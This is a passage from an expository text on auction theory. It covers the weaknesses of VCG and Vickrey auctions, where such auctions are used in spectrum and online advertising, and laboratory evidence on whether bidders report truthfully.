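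Honest bidders may also avoid a merger that would create value. Suppose bidders 2 and 3, with their original values, could make the pair worth $4 + X$ billion by merging. The merged company would have to pay $2 billion for the pair, so the merger is profitable only if $X$ is more than 2.

All these problems disappear if bidder 1 would pay $1 billion for each licence instead of $2 billion for the pair. The government then earns $2 billion. Ausubel and Milgrom trace the difference to whether the items are *substitutes* for every bidder, meaning that a higher price for one item never makes the bidder want less of another. If they are, none of these problems can arise. If the items fail to be substitutes for just one bidder, there are values for the other bidders that produce all of the problems, even if each of those bidders values a bundle at the sum of its items' values.

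Ausubel and Milgrom judge revenue by a competitive standard, the *core*, which contains the outcomes where no group that includes the seller could do better by trading among themselves. When bidders 2 and 3 pay nothing, bidder 1 can offer the government $1 billion for both licences, a deal that would benefit bidder 1 and the government. Charging the two winners $1 billion each would rule this out. But by the uniqueness theorem, an auction that did so couldn't also be truthful while always choosing the best allocation. Bidder 2 could lower its payment by reporting a value of $0.5 billion, because it would still win and would pay no more than that, leaving bidder 3 to pay the other $1.5 billion.

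### Objections from practice

Rothkopf wrote in 2007 that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever used the general VCG process in real commerce. His paper lists thirteen objections, including some that earlier sections have covered, such as the effort of finding the best allocation, bad equilibria and budget deficits. He also describes a bidder he advised, who valued a spectrum licence at $85 million but could raise only $65 million. The seller could not have known this, because the bidding stopped at $65 million.

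Other objections concern what happens outside the model:

- **A dishonest designer.** If the two highest bids are $15 and $10, the seller can invent a bid of $14 and earn $4 more. A buyer can do the same. In the bridge example, the contractor who asked for 40 should receive 55, but the city could claim that somebody had asked for 41. A trusted third party who handles the bids isn't a complete safeguard, because the designer can get a friend to send in a false one.
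- **Secrets.** Suppose a contractor truthfully bids $100 million and wins, and the next bid is $150 million. If the bids are public, everybody knows that the contractor has $50 million to spare, including the banks and unions it still has to negotiate with. It would have done better to bid more. Voters may also ask why the government paid $150 million for a job that somebody offered to do for $100 million.
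- **The cost of bidding.** One bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 10, and another's is uniform between 5 and 10. The first bidder is sure to lose whenever its value is below 5, so if preparing a bid costs anything at all, it won't bid. The seller's average revenue then falls from 4.58 to 3.33.
- **Later auctions.** Alice needs one ton of sand by Wednesday and would pay $1,000 for it. Bob sells a ton on Monday and another on Tuesday, each in a Vickrey auction. If Alice expects to get Tuesday's sand for $600, she should bid only $600 on Monday, so she has to guess about her competitors after all.

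The payments can also be unfair. In an example from Ausubel and Milgrom, two bidders compete for two identical items. The first would pay 12 for one item and 13 for both, and the second would pay 12 for one and 20 for both. Each wins one item, but the first pays $20 - 12 = 8$ and the second pays $13 - 12 = 1$.

Some of these objections have answers. Ausubel and Milgrom point out that encryption can let people check an auction's result without seeing the bids, and that many people are willing to give eBay, Amazon and Google their maximum bids, so secrecy isn't always a decisive concern. The importance of each objection also depends on the sale. Rothkopf says that the gap between a large bid and a small payment may be decisive when a government sells very valuable assets, but a minor issue in an industrial purchase with plenty of competition.

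### Where it has been used

Governments have sold spectrum using a relative of VCG called the *combinatorial clock auction*. Prices rise until demand no longer exceeds supply, then bidders submit bids for whole packages, and winners pay prices based on Vickrey's idea. Levin and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Are Dynamic Vickrey Auctions Practical*, report that the format was becoming more popular for large spectrum sales, but that its equilibria need not be truthful. Bidders may ask for more or less than they want, or bid in ways that hurt their rivals.

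Online advertising suits VCG better. By 2014 Facebook was selling its advertisements in a VCG auction, and most exchanges for display advertisements used Vickrey's auction. Many of these exchanges, including Google's, have since changed to auctions in which winners pay their own bids. Search engines then mostly used a *generalised second-price* auction, in which each advertiser pays the next advertiser's bid for every click.

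In the search engines' generalised auction, unlike in VCG, an advertiser can gain by bidding less than its true value. Suppose a page has two advertising slots that bring 100 clicks and 50 clicks, and three advertisers value a click at 10, 8 and 4. If everybody bids honestly, the first advertiser gets the top slot, pays 8 per click and gains $100 \times (10 - 8) = 200$. If it bid 7 instead, it would get the lower slot, pay 4 per click and gain $50 \times (10 - 4) = 300$.

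Under VCG, the first advertiser pays the value of the clicks that the others lose because of its presence. If it were absent, the second advertiser would get 50 more clicks, worth 400, and the third would get 50 clicks, worth 200. The first advertiser therefore pays 600 and has a net gain of 400. In the lower slot it would pay 200 and have a net gain of 300, so it prefers to bid honestly. Since each advertiser can use only one slot, the slots are substitutes, and the problems of the licence auction don't arise.

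### Do people report truthfully?

The theory assumes that players see that honesty is best and act on it. In the laboratory, many don't.

Levin, Kagel and Harstad (1987), in *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values*, compared Vickrey's sealed-bid auction with an ascending auction. Each participant knew what the item was worth to them, but if one person's value was high, the others' were likely to be high too. Bidding one's value is still a dominant strategy in this setting.

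EconPort's *English Auction and Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auction*, a page of an online handbook on experiments, describes how the two auctions were run. In the sealed auction, participants wrote down their bids, and the experimenter then posted all the bids and the winner's profit. In the ascending auction, a clock raised the price in small steps, and bidders dropped out until one was left. A participant who acts on their true value gets the same result in either auction, but prices were significantly higher in the sealed auction.

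Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, give figures for the sealed auction. Business and economics students at the University of Houston bid in groups of 5 or 10. Before each round, the experimenters drew each participant's value at random between $0 and $28.30. Participants started with $10 and kept what they earned. The table compares their bids with their values, counting bids within five cents of the value as equal to it.

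| Group size | Bid below value | Bid equal to value | Bid above value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.7% | 27.0% | 67.2% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 32.5% | 57.9% |

On average, participants bid about $1 above their value, whatever that value was, so they were not bidding at random. When Kagel and Levin changed the rule so that winners paid their own bids, about 90% of bids were below value, as the theory predicts.

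Experience with the sealed auction didn't help much. Only 2 of 21 participants ended a session with five or more honest bids in a row. Kagel and Levin think participants overbid because it seems to raise the chance of winning at no cost, since the winner pays somebody else's bid. Overbidding also rarely loses them money. In groups of five, winners lost money about a quarter of the time, so each participant had about a one in twenty chance of a loss in each round. In the ascending auction, anybody who bids above their value and wins loses money, and participants there learned to stop at their value after a few rounds.

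The overbidding does less harm to efficiency when bidders add similar amounts to their values. *Efficiency in Second-Price Auctions*, which re-examines the 1993 data, finds that as the sessions went on, the item went more often to the person who valued it most. People overbid just as frequently, but the amounts they added became more alike. If two people value an item at $20 and $18 and both add $1, the first still wins, but pays $19 instead of $18. If only the second adds anything, and adds $3, the second wins, pays $20 and loses $2.

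Results for public projects are worse. Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000), in *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, ran simple tests of the pivot rule. The experimenters found that misreporting was much more costly than they had expected, even compared with earlier experiments on related mechanisms, and could not explain why. Toshiji Kawagoe and Toru Mori found in 2001 that more people reported honestly when they had a detailed table of payoffs, but fewer than half of the reports were honest even then. A dishonest report often changes nothing for the person who makes it, so participants get little feedback to learn from.

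In 2017, Shengwu Li proposed an explanation for the success of ascending auctions. He calls a strategy *obviously dominant* if, at the point where another strategy would first depart from it, even the best result of departing is no better than the worst result of carrying on. Suppose an item is worth 10 to you in a sealed second-price auction. The worst result of bidding 10 is a gain of 0, while the best result of bidding 12 is winning and paying almost nothing, a gain of nearly 10. To see that bidding 12 is a mistake, you have to compare the two bids against each possible set of rival bids.

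If an item is worth 10 to you, you only need to look at the current price in an ascending auction. At a price of 9, dropping out gives you 0, and staying in until 10 can't give you less. Once the price reaches 10, staying in can't give you more than 0. In Li's experiments, people followed the dominant strategy significantly more often in the ascending auction than in the sealed-bid auction.

A designer who can't replace the sealed reports with a clock can try to explain the rule better, for instance by describing it to each player as a menu that their own report can't change. Yannai Gonczarowski and colleagues tested such descriptions in 2024, in a laboratory experiment on matching applicants to places without money. Many participants learned to work out what the matching procedure would do without realising that honesty was safe. Participants given menu descriptions learned that honesty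 was safe significantly better than those given other explanations, but on average their behaviour changed only a little. The participants who understood this best reported honestly at very high rates.
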